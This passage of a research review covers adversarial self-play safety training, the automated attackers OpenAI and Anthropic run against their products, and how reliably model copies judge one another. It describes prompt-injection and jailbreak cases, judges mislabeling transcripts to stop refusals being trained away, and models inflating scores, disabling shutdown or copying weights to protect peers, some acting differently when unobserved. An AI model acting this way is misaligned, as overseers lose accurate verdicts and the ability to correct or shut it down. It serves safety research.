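To compare attackers, La Malfa and colleagues gave each one 100 harmful requests to rewrite and sent the results to the same untrained model. GPT-5.4 counted an attack as a success if the answer gave substantive harmful help. At 3B parameters, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded 35% of the time and Self-RedTeam's attacker 18%. At 7B, the figures were 24% and 9%. Even with 100 requests, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

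At 3B, however, part of the gap arose because Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote remarks about how to improve the prompt instead of a usable request, which has little to do with skill at deception. The 7B attacker wrote coherent requests, but they were thinly disguised and short, averaging 90 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 251 for its rival's.

La Malfa and colleagues also tested their attacker against Self-RedTeam's defender, and Self-RedTeam's attacker against theirs. Their attacker succeeded 17% of the time with 3B-parameter models and 18% with 7B-parameter models, while Self-RedTeam's attacker succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes. The researchers conclude that Self-RedTeam's defender is markedly more permissive. This doesn't follow, because the attacker and the defender both change between the two matches, and a stronger attacker would produce the same gap.

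The results against the untrained model help to partly separate the two effects. At 7B, Self-RedTeam's defender cut its opponent's success from 24% to 18%, a fall of a quarter. The defender with its own adapter cut its opponent's success from 9% to 6%, a fall of a third. At 3B, the falls were about half and two thirds, respectively. The defenders with adapters did slightly better, but most of the gap in the cross-play results seems to come from the attackers.

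The standard tests of the defenders tell a similar story:

| Size and test | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 3B, HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 7B, HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| 14B, HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

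Separate adapters do much better at 3B, about the same at 7B and mostly worse at 14B. On plain harmful requests from another test set, 2.2% succeeded on the 14B model with an adapter, compared with 1.7% on the original model.

The 7B result does not fit well with the argument that shared weights weaken the attacker and so leave the defender undertrained. At that size, the attacker with its own adapter was more than twice as successful, yet the defender trained with it was no safer overall than Self-RedTeam's. Either the attacker became stronger too late in training to affect the defender, or the qualities that help an attacker succeed against an untrained model are not quite the ones that make it useful for training a defender.

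A better reason to use adapters is that they preserve the model's existing abilities. Average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% for the 3B model under Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% with adapters. But training with adapters can also collapse. With a rank-32 adapter, the 7B model answered 90.4% of benign requests after 50 training steps and only 3.2% after 100. La Malfa and colleagues report that a collapsed model typically prints rows of exclamation marks.

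### AdvGame

AdvGame, from Paulus and colleagues, uses two complete models and updates both at every step. The attacker writes two new versions of each seed request, and a judge discards any that have changed the seed's meaning. The defender writes two answers to each remaining version. A second judge compares both answers with the seed and picks the better one. It does not see the attacker's version, so the attacker cannot use that version to mislead the judge.

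A judge chooses between the attacker's two requests by comparing the defender's better answer to each. This trains the attacker against a slightly better defender than the current one.

These choices produce pairs of a winner *w* and a loser *l*. AdvGame trains on them with direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no numerical reward. If π is the probability that the model now gives to a text and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave it, the quantity to minimise is

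−log σ(β [log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the starting model. The texts themselves come from a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes.

Paulus and colleagues tested the results with GPT-4o as the judge. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success was:

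| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 16.8% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker learns only the output format | 16.6% | 5.1% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores each answer separately | 30.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 49.5% | 19.9% | 25.0% |

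AdvGame is far ahead of Self-RedTeam here. It still answered 94.4% of disguised benign requests, and its score on a hard conversation test rose from 55.5 to 61.3. But AdvGame also used more compute. It had 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours (at most 768 GPU-hours), while a Self-RedTeam run uses 8 to 16 GPU-hours.

In AdvGame, when the attacker learned the output format but never learned to attack better, training still cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against the defender from 69.6% to 16.6%. Letting the attacker improve lowered the rate further, to 8.5%, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Most of AdvGame's gain therefore comes from practice on rewritten requests with a good training signal. Weight averaging and the choice of judge both mattered more than whether the attacker learned.

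Llama-3.1-8B did less well. AdvGame cut WildJailbreak attacks from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the model answered only 69.9% of disguised benign requests, down from 98.8%. With Self-RedTeam, it answered 72.8%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that Llama is a weaker attacker and rarely makes a benign request look truly suspicious, so the defender gets too little practice at recognising one. If this plausible explanation is right, benign seeds protect against over-refusal only as well as the attacker can disguise them.

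### Gains that come from fooling the judge

A defender's reward can rise because it becomes safer or because it finds unsafe answers that the judge labels safe, and the two look the same on a graph of rewards. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each answer separately instead of comparing answers in pairs, rewards on their validation prompts looked better, but the defender did much worse on independent tests. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% under paired comparisons. They interpret this as the models exploiting the judge, which seems the best explanation.

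Liu and colleagues offer several reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains did not come from exploiting WildGuard, the classifier used as the judge in training. They trained the 7B model again with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the judge and tested it with WildGuard. If the original gains came from exploiting WildGuard, this model should have scored worse than the original, but it scored better on 8 of 11 measures. The tests with adaptive attackers also used other judges, including GPT-4o for X-Teaming, and attack success still fell.

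Their remaining argument is that Self-RedTeam improves on all four of the test sets that come with their own labels, including DAN. The one exception in their results is Llama's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT, which fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. The argument is also weaker than it sounds, because something still has to decide whether each new answer is a refusal, even if labels can settle whether the request is harmful.

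The retest by Paulus and colleagues is better evidence because they had no stake in a good result for Self-RedTeam. With GPT-4o judging harm, the 7B model kept most of its improvement on WildJailbreak and HarmBench. It showed no improvement on DAN, where attacks succeeded 36.3% of the time before and after training, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 37.2%, a smaller improvement than the fall from 30.5% to 18.5% in the original paper. Most of Self-RedTeam's improvement on requests like its training seeds therefore appears to be real, and some of the rest depends on the judge.

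Papers also report different scores for the same model before training. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B fails on 86.4% of disguised WildJailbreak requests according to Liu and colleagues, 89.7% according to La Malfa and colleagues, and 69.6% according to Paulus and colleagues. This 20-point difference is larger than many of the disputed gains, so only comparisons within a paper are very useful.

The collapsed adapter scored 100% attack success on WildJailbreak and DAN, the score of a model that complies with every attack. If its answers were the usual rows of exclamation marks, they helped nobody do anything harmful, and the scoring does not work on nonsense.

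### Other ways to divide the roles

Like MAGIC, *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains attacker and defender in turn. Each model learns by imitating its own successful attempts while the other stays fixed, and training stops after two rounds. The defender starts afresh each round. When Paulus and colleagues tested the published model, only 0.1% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, but the model came close to refusing everything, answering only 11.2% of disguised benign requests. It scored 4.4 on the hard conversation test, against 41.0 for the Llama model from AdvGame.

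In TriPlay-RL (Tan and colleagues, 2026), the judge learns alongside the attacker and defender. La Malfa and colleagues describe this third role, the evaluator, as a way to stabilise training. A judge that learns could come to recognise answers that used to fool it. But training then has no fixed standard, because changes in the judge alter what counts as winning for both the attacker and the defender. This makes it even more important to test the finished defender with an independent judge.

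### Attacks unlike those in training

These experiments give good evidence that small open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, can learn to resist rewritten harmful requests. The evidence weakens as the attacks become less like those in training. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still beats Self-RedTeam's defenders most of the time. AdvGame's Llama model fails on 42.0% of DAN attacks, while three other defences that Paulus and colleagues tested, including one by Wang and colleagues, fail on 1% or fewer.

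GCG's attacks differ even more from those used in training. GCG uses the target's weights to search for a string of characters, often meaningless to a person, that makes the target comply. It succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame's 7B Qwen model, compared with 7.2% for PAIR, whose attacks are written in ordinary language. GCG succeeded slightly less often against Self-RedTeam's defender, at 23.4%, even though that defender was far weaker against PAIR. AdvGame's penalty for drifting keeps its attacker's text readable, and Paulus and colleagues say they do not aim to stop attacks like GCG.

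Finding a dormant behaviour with an unknown trigger is a different problem, and none of these teams trained or tested a model with such a behaviour planted in it. The attacker always starts from a seed request and looks for a better way to disguise it. In one pass through its seeds, Self-RedTeam produces about 13,000 rewritten requests. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, the pass would have about a 1.3% chance of hitting it at least once.

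Greater variety of the kind Liu and colleagues measured would not necessarily help an attacker find a trigger. Their 35 tactics are ways to make a harmful request look acceptable, whereas a trigger might be a date or a user's job title. An attacker could learn every tactic without trying either.

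## Automated attackers used on production models

OpenAI and Anthropic run automated attackers against the models they sell. These attackers use far more computing power than Self-RedTeam or AdvGame did, and they target complete products with email, browsers and other tools attached. OpenAI trains its attacker by self-play. Anthropic has its model, Claude, search for ways past the safeguards on other versions of Claude, without training it specially for the role.

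### From the Atlas browser to GPT-Red

OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, includes a ChatGPT agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The agent can do most of what the user can, so a prompt injection in a web page or an email could make it use those abilities against the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to find such injections before real attackers do.

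Before committing to an attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tests it again, several times if necessary. This record is much more informative than a pass or fail result, especially when an attack has to steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI relies on its access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, to stay ahead of them.

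In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. The company trained the agent on the attacks that still worked, then gave the new version to all Atlas users. It reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. But OpenAI gives no success rates before or after the retraining, and it says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

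GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the idea to many products at once. Each training scenario has a threat model, which defines what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It is rewarded for causing a valid failure, while the defenders are rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing their task. This discourages over-refusal, because a defender that ignores its inbox to be safe doesn't finish its task.

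According to OpenAI's announcement, the company finished training GPT-Red against its varied group of defenders, then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, but trained GPT-5.6 with ordinary adversarial training against a fixed attacker. The equilibrium theorem is therefore of little help here, because GPT-Red could not adapt its strategy to GPT-5.6.

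### What OpenAI's figures count

The main results have different targets and different denominators. Sol is the largest of the GPT-5.6 models.

| Result | Target | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 84%, against 13% for human testers | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios in which the attacker succeeded |
| 3 out of 3 | A live vending-machine agent | Malicious goals achieved |
| Six times fewer failures | GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the best production model of four months earlier | Failures on OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections |
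| 0.05% | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's attempts at direct injection that succeeded |

The first two results concern the attacker's strength. For the comparison with human testers, OpenAI rebuilt a published prompt-injection contest whose scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the success rate per scenario depends on how many attempts each side has, which the announcement does not give. GPT-5.1 was also an easy target in one respect, because OpenAI did not start using GPT-Red's predecessors in training until GPT-5.3.

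An AI agent built by Andon Labs managed the vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation. It then made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The trial shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a real system that the attacker only partly knows, though testing one machine is not enough to estimate a success rate.

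OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had instructions to attack but no special training for it. On ten new tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded more often and used fewer tokens. So the special training seems to have added attacking ability beyond what a strong general model already has.

"Six times fewer failures" doesn't show how often the model still fails, because it could describe a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. OpenAI also reports that one class of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The company found no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in needless refusals.

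### Why 0.05% is less impressive than it looks

GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at a rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000 attempts. OpenAI measured this rate in scenarios it had held out of training, which strengthens the test because the model had not simply memorised the answers. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

Suppose ten kinds of attack work on a model and GPT-Red has learned nine of them. The tenth is missing from both the training and the test, so the model could score 0.05% whether it always resists the tenth kind or never does. New scenarios don't help much, because GPT-Red uses the same nine kinds of attack in each one.

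The history of OpenAI's own models suggests that this worry is justified. The company trained every production model from GPT-5.3 onwards against one of GPT-Red's predecessors, but GPT-Red still broke nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. Resistance to one attacker evidently gave these models little protection from a stronger one. GPT-5.6 may be different, but a low failure rate against GPT-Red cannot establish that. A better test would be to resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the target, or to use an attacker that someone else has built. In the smaller self-play experiments, too, defenders did best on attacks that resembled their training.

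Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, argue that evaluations should differ from the methods used in training. Their own experiment gives a small example of what can go wrong even when the test questions are new. They had one of OpenAI's models, GPT-6.1 Sol, repair a version of Google's Gemma whose tendency to refuse had been removed. GPT-6.1 Sol could measure its progress on 338 questions any number of times, and they held back another 337 from the same two sources. On the held-back questions, the repaired model gave harmful help in 1 of 663 judgments, down from 470. But it refused harmless requests in 25 of 348, up from none, which exceeded the limit of five percentage points that applied during development.

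The 0.05% figure also covers only direct injections. Security researchers usually call an injection direct when the attacker addresses the model, and indirect when it reaches the model through something like a web page. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol is right more than 97% of the time on several of its indirect injection benchmarks, so the failure rate on those could be almost 3%.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was tested in other ways besides GPT-Red. The model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, describes attacks by human experts and outside testers, as well as more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests with little change. The search took about 900 times as many GPU-hours as AdvGame's largest training runs. The 0.05% figure does not cover attacks by testers using other methods, so their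 results deserve more weight than the figure's precision.

### Anvil searches without a training partner

Anthropic protects Claude with classifiers that check conversations for dangerous content and block it. For a long time, it relied on people to test them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that human testers spent over 1,700 hours on an improved set of classifiers. No attack drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

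In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method whose findings would be "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults (original wording in *Previous goals*). In October, the company announced that it had succeeded. Across eight questions about biological weapons, each tried on three generations of classifiers, its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

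The company described the system in detail in November under the name Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on that description, explains that Anvil starts many separate Claude sessions at once. Each session sends a request to the protected model, reads the reply and decides what to try next. Researchers can suggest starting strategies.

Neither side's weights change during Anvil's search, so it involves no self-play. Anthropic's staff study the failures and release better classifiers. Anvil doesn't require training an attacker, and it improves whenever Anthropic builds a stronger Claude. The drawback is that failure doesn't make a strategy less likely to be tried in the next session, whereas reinforcement learning would. The variety of Anvil's attacks depends on what Claude generates and what the researchers suggest.

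Good tools also seem to matter. Anthropic's previous automated attacker completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118 on a similar budget. The older system lacked Anvil's tools for probing the classifiers' scores and exploring complicated strategies. If outsiders cannot see those scores, some of Anvil's lead over human testers comes from being able to see them.

### Human and automated testers compared

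Anthropic compared Anvil with people in several ways:

| Comparison | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| More severe finding, 24 combinations of biological question and classifier | 0 | 23 |
| Protected models made to complete a cyberattack task unaided | 2 of 22 combinations | 24 of 24 |
| Requests before the first serious leak of hidden reasoning | about 102,200 | 435 |
| Types of strategy found, out of 54 | 48 | 36 |

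The biological result is strong because Anvil had to beat the best of many submissions each time. On some questions, though, the best submission may have been weak. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more. If nobody submitted a successful jailbreak for the other four, any real success by Anvil would have won.

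In the cybersecurity test, outside experts reported success in 11 of the 22 combinations they tried. Anthropic rejected nine of these because the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code. This rule makes sense for a test of the safeguards, since the protected model did not do all the work. But a real attacker would also use a second model, so the experts' 11 successes may better reflect the danger. Anvil's perfect score is impressive under either rule, and its first successes took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

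The third comparison concerns Claude's private reasoning, which Anthropic hides from users. The report's headline ratio of 235 to 1 compares first successes, and the timing of a first success is partly luck. 智东西 also gives a more reliable figure: Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks after as many requests as the experts needed for their first serious leak. The worst leaks each side found were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage here was in speed and coverage.

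In samples of attacks on the biological classifiers, people used a wider range of strategies than Anvil. Claude sorted the attacks into 54 types, of which both sides used 30, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. Anvil generally carried out the shared strategies better, with a higher average score on 21 of the 30. The strategies that only Anvil used also scored higher than those that only people used, with a median of 0.65 compared with 0.38.

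In the sample, Anvil missed a third of the known types of strategy. Those it missed tended to be weak, and Anvil is clearly the better choice for a developer who needs to find the most severe failure quickly. But a weak strategy can become important once the developer has blocked the strong ones. The missed strategies also make Anthropic's claim to have surpassed its testers "in aggregate" a little less straightforward, despite the 23 wins out of 24. Anthropic published the goal months before it had the result, so it couldn't choose an easier criterion afterwards.

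Anvil's results also suggest that human testers' failure to break safeguards is weak evidence that the safeguards are nearly unbreakable. Two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests testing the cybersecurity safeguards of two recent Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and found no universal jailbreak. Yet Anvil succeeded at every individual task on which the experts had failed. The two results are compatible because a universal jailbreak is harder to find than a single success.

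### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

Anthropic used Anvil to improve the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning, and measured the progress in three ways:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests until half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests until half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
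| Success of real attempts by users, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success of real attempts by users, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The miss rate on stored attacks fell by a factor of almost 80, but the same improvements only about tripled the number of requests an adaptive attacker needed to succeed. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a developer who looked only at the stored attacks would think the problem was nearly solved. OpenAI's 0.05% comes from a test somewhere between these two. GPT-Red writes new attacks and reacts to the replies, but GPT-5.6 has already been trained against its usual methods.

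The real attempts are the most valuable evidence in the table because Anthropic did not choose the attackers. They also became less successful, which suggests that progress against Anvil also helps against other people's attacks. Anthropic notes that it made other improvements at the same time, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to Anvil.

The number of messages an attack takes is again the natural measure of the cybersecurity safeguards. Most tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages without the safeguards, and the same tasks took 1,000 to 10,000 with them. The largest increase was 28-fold. Needing that many more messages could well stop a casual attacker or give the company time to notice a persistent one, but it would not stop a patient attacker with many accounts.

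### Why the companies keep their attackers private

OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-Red in malicious skills, and if the model were public, people could use it to attack anyone's agent. The company therefore keeps it separate from the models it deploys, which learn from its attacks without learning to write them. This separation also addresses Paulus and colleagues' objection to using a single model as both attacker and defender.

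Anvil needs a version of Claude without the usual safeguards, though it has no specially trained weights to keep secret. When Anthropic left the safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of the attacking model's sessions, usually at the first request, so an ordinary customer can't easily use Claude to build a similar attacker. This protection may not last, because Anvil's success depends mainly on the ability of the underlying model, and someone with a strong enough model without safeguards could presumably build something similar.

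Because GPT-Red is kept private, other researchers cannot run it on a different company's model or look for the kinds of attack it has never learned. The companies also choose the benchmarks and decide which results to publish. Some of this is unavoidable, but outsiders could attack the finished models with their own tools. This would keep GPT-Red private and test whether the 0.05% figure holds against a new attacker.

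### Attacks from outside

These systems all look for ways an outsider could misuse or hijack a model. That is a sensible priority for products with many users, and the scale of the search provides much better evidence about these risks than anything from small open models. But searches set up this way are unlikely to discover a dormant behaviour.

In GPT-Red's scenarios, the threat model fixes what the attacker can change. The attacker could in principle write a trigger phrase into an email, but it could set a date or the user's employer only in a scenario that allowed this. The threat model also fixes what counts as success, so an agent that resisted the injection and finished its task but quietly deleted a log file would presumably receive full credit. Anvil has the same limitation, because it starts each session with a known harmful task and looks for a way to get it done.

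Anthropic's roadmap lists preventing misuse under safeguards, and harm that models might cause on their own initiative under alignment. For alignment, the company planned to test its assessments on models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. In October 2026, it reported that it had done this, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

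## How well copies of a model judge one another

Every attack success rate depends on a judge, and the cheapest capable judge a developer has is often another copy of the model under test. Because the two copies are equally capable, the judge can usually follow what the other did. It may also be able to tell where to look for failures, since whatever makes one copy fail will probably make the other fail too.

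A model judging a copy of itself may share the copy's blind spots, prefer answers that resemble its own, or deliberately protect another AI from an unfavourable judgement. Researchers have found some evidence of all three problems, though they are easier to avoid in some cases than in others.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose that two examiners each miss 10% of a model's failures. If their errors are independent, both miss the same failure only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same failures, the second examiner adds nothing, and together they still miss 10%. More generally, if each misses a share *m*,

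share that both miss = *m*² + κ*m*(1 − *m*)

where κ is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

| κ | Failures that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even with a moderate overlap (κ = 0.5), more than five times as many failures escape both examiners as would if their errors were independent.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of κ that also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models.

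Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often a second examiner would miss what the first missed. Models from the same company agreed slightly more. The closest match in the data to two versions of one model was a Llama model and a relative that can also read images, which agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

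Errors that a judge shares with the model it is judging affect the scores it gives. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key. Under this method, a judge would give full marks to a copy that always gave the same answers, however many were wrong. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models.

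Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The correlation between the scores a judge gave and its similarity to the models it marked averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

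These are tests of knowledge, but a judge needs little knowledge to recognise instructions for making a poison. The problem is likely to be worse for subtle failures, such as a security flaw in otherwise good code, because a judge that would have written the same flaw is unlikely to flag it.

Adding judges may not help if they decide by vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A safety tester could use this by investigating whenever any judge objects, but that could produce many false alarms. If each of 15 judges wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, independently of the others, 54% of safe answers would be flagged by at least one judge.

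### Examiners from another company

Dormant behaviours are another reason to avoid using a copy of a model as its judge. If a transcript contains the trigger for such a behaviour, the trigger may also affect the copy reading it, and so change the verdict in the cases where accuracy matters most. This is a conjecture, but using a judge from an unrelated model family is an easy precaution.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a larger version of this precaution in the summer of 2025, when each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards so they could test the models themselves. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than Claude, but that the reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual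 accuracy and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3.

The exchange brought in test scenarios and ideas of what counts as a failure that another copy of the same model would be less likely to supply. But it did not measure how many failures the outside tests caught that the developer's own tests had missed. The results of Kim and colleagues also suggest that two strong models from different companies are only partly independent.

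### Favour towards a model's own work

A model is lenient towards errors it shares with the model it judges, and it might also prefer its own writing even when another answer is just as good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model compared its own summaries with those of another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. For any two of the models, the average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, which would not happen if they agreed about quality.

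GPT-4 could identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, the models' preference for that work grew roughly in proportion to their ability to recognise it. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, although the measurements were noisy. GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

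Favouritism is hard to separate from poor judgement, because a model tends to be a poor judge of the same hard questions it answers wrongly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter measure of favouritism: the difference between how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer and how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability.

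Recent results conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know whose work they were scoring. Labelling work as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered the score, regardless of who had produced the work.

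The tasks may explain the difference. Chae and colleagues had models score selections, which carry no writing style, while the medical judges read full answers. Models most likely favour text that resembles their own and also respond to labels. Removing names is worth doing, but it addresses only the labels. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias persists even with detailed marking criteria, and that it is stronger when the judge recognises an answer as its own.

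A preference for familiar prose might not matter much in safety testing, where the judge has to decide whether an action was dangerous. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having ten models rate the same action twice, once in a fresh conversation as something to review, and once in the conversation where the model had apparently just taken it.

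Models were more lenient when they judged their own actions in the same conversation than when they judged them in a fresh one. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. In another, the probability that a model would rate a working piece of code above a broken one was 0.99 in a fresh conversation and 0.89 when it rated the code in the same reply that produced it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

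Telling a model that it had written the code or taken the action had little effect, so a copy judging in a fresh conversation should avoid most of this bias. Developers also need to test their judges under realistic conditions. The bias was much weaker for actions that other models had taken, so a test on a fixed set of examples can make a model look better at monitoring itself than it is.

### Verdicts with consequences

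A judge may also recognise a failure and still give the wrong verdict. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI models, and others mass surveillance. The judges only had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

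When the prompt included a warning that the correct label would be used to train future models not to refuse, five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls. Four judges from other companies did so in 1% to 14%. The researchers then reversed the warning, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% on the same transcripts. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that Claude had refused, and that a truthful label would train away good behaviour.

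The comparison between companies is weak because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of. The change within each Claude judge is much stronger evidence. It shows that these judges protected a behaviour they valued, but it doesn't show that they would protect any copy of Claude whatever it did. This distinction is little help to a developer looking for a hidden flaw, because a copy with the same flaw may also approve of it.

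Stricter marking instructions reduced Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%. But the model then gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, often because it refused the task, so it was correct only about 18% of the time. Removing the warning still left 27.8% of labels wrong. A developer should avoid telling a judge what its verdict is for, and should check its labels against known answers. This matters especially in self-play, where the verdicts are rewards. A small classifier such as the one in Self-RedTeam has less opportunity to reason about consequences, though it can still make ordinary mistakes.

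Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, studied judges that knew a bad verdict would shut down another AI. In one scenario, a model scored 20 pieces of work by an AI agent it had supposedly worked with before. The work was bad enough to fail, and nobody asked the judge to protect the agent. Across this and other scenarios, all eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown or copying the agent's weights elsewhere. The highest rate of such behaviour was 99%. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some judges graded accurately when they thought people were watching, then changed the scores when they thought nobody was.

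*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of most results, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. Its most useful addition was a test that replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in this test were about as lenient towards the human as towards the AI, so their behaviour looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than loyalty to other AIs. Such leniency would still corrupt a safety test, but hiding the consequences of a low score from the judge should help.

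### The agents that found one another

A judge can be lenient on its own, and copies that can communicate might also cooperate against the people testing them. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents did something close to this, though none had been assigned to judge the others.

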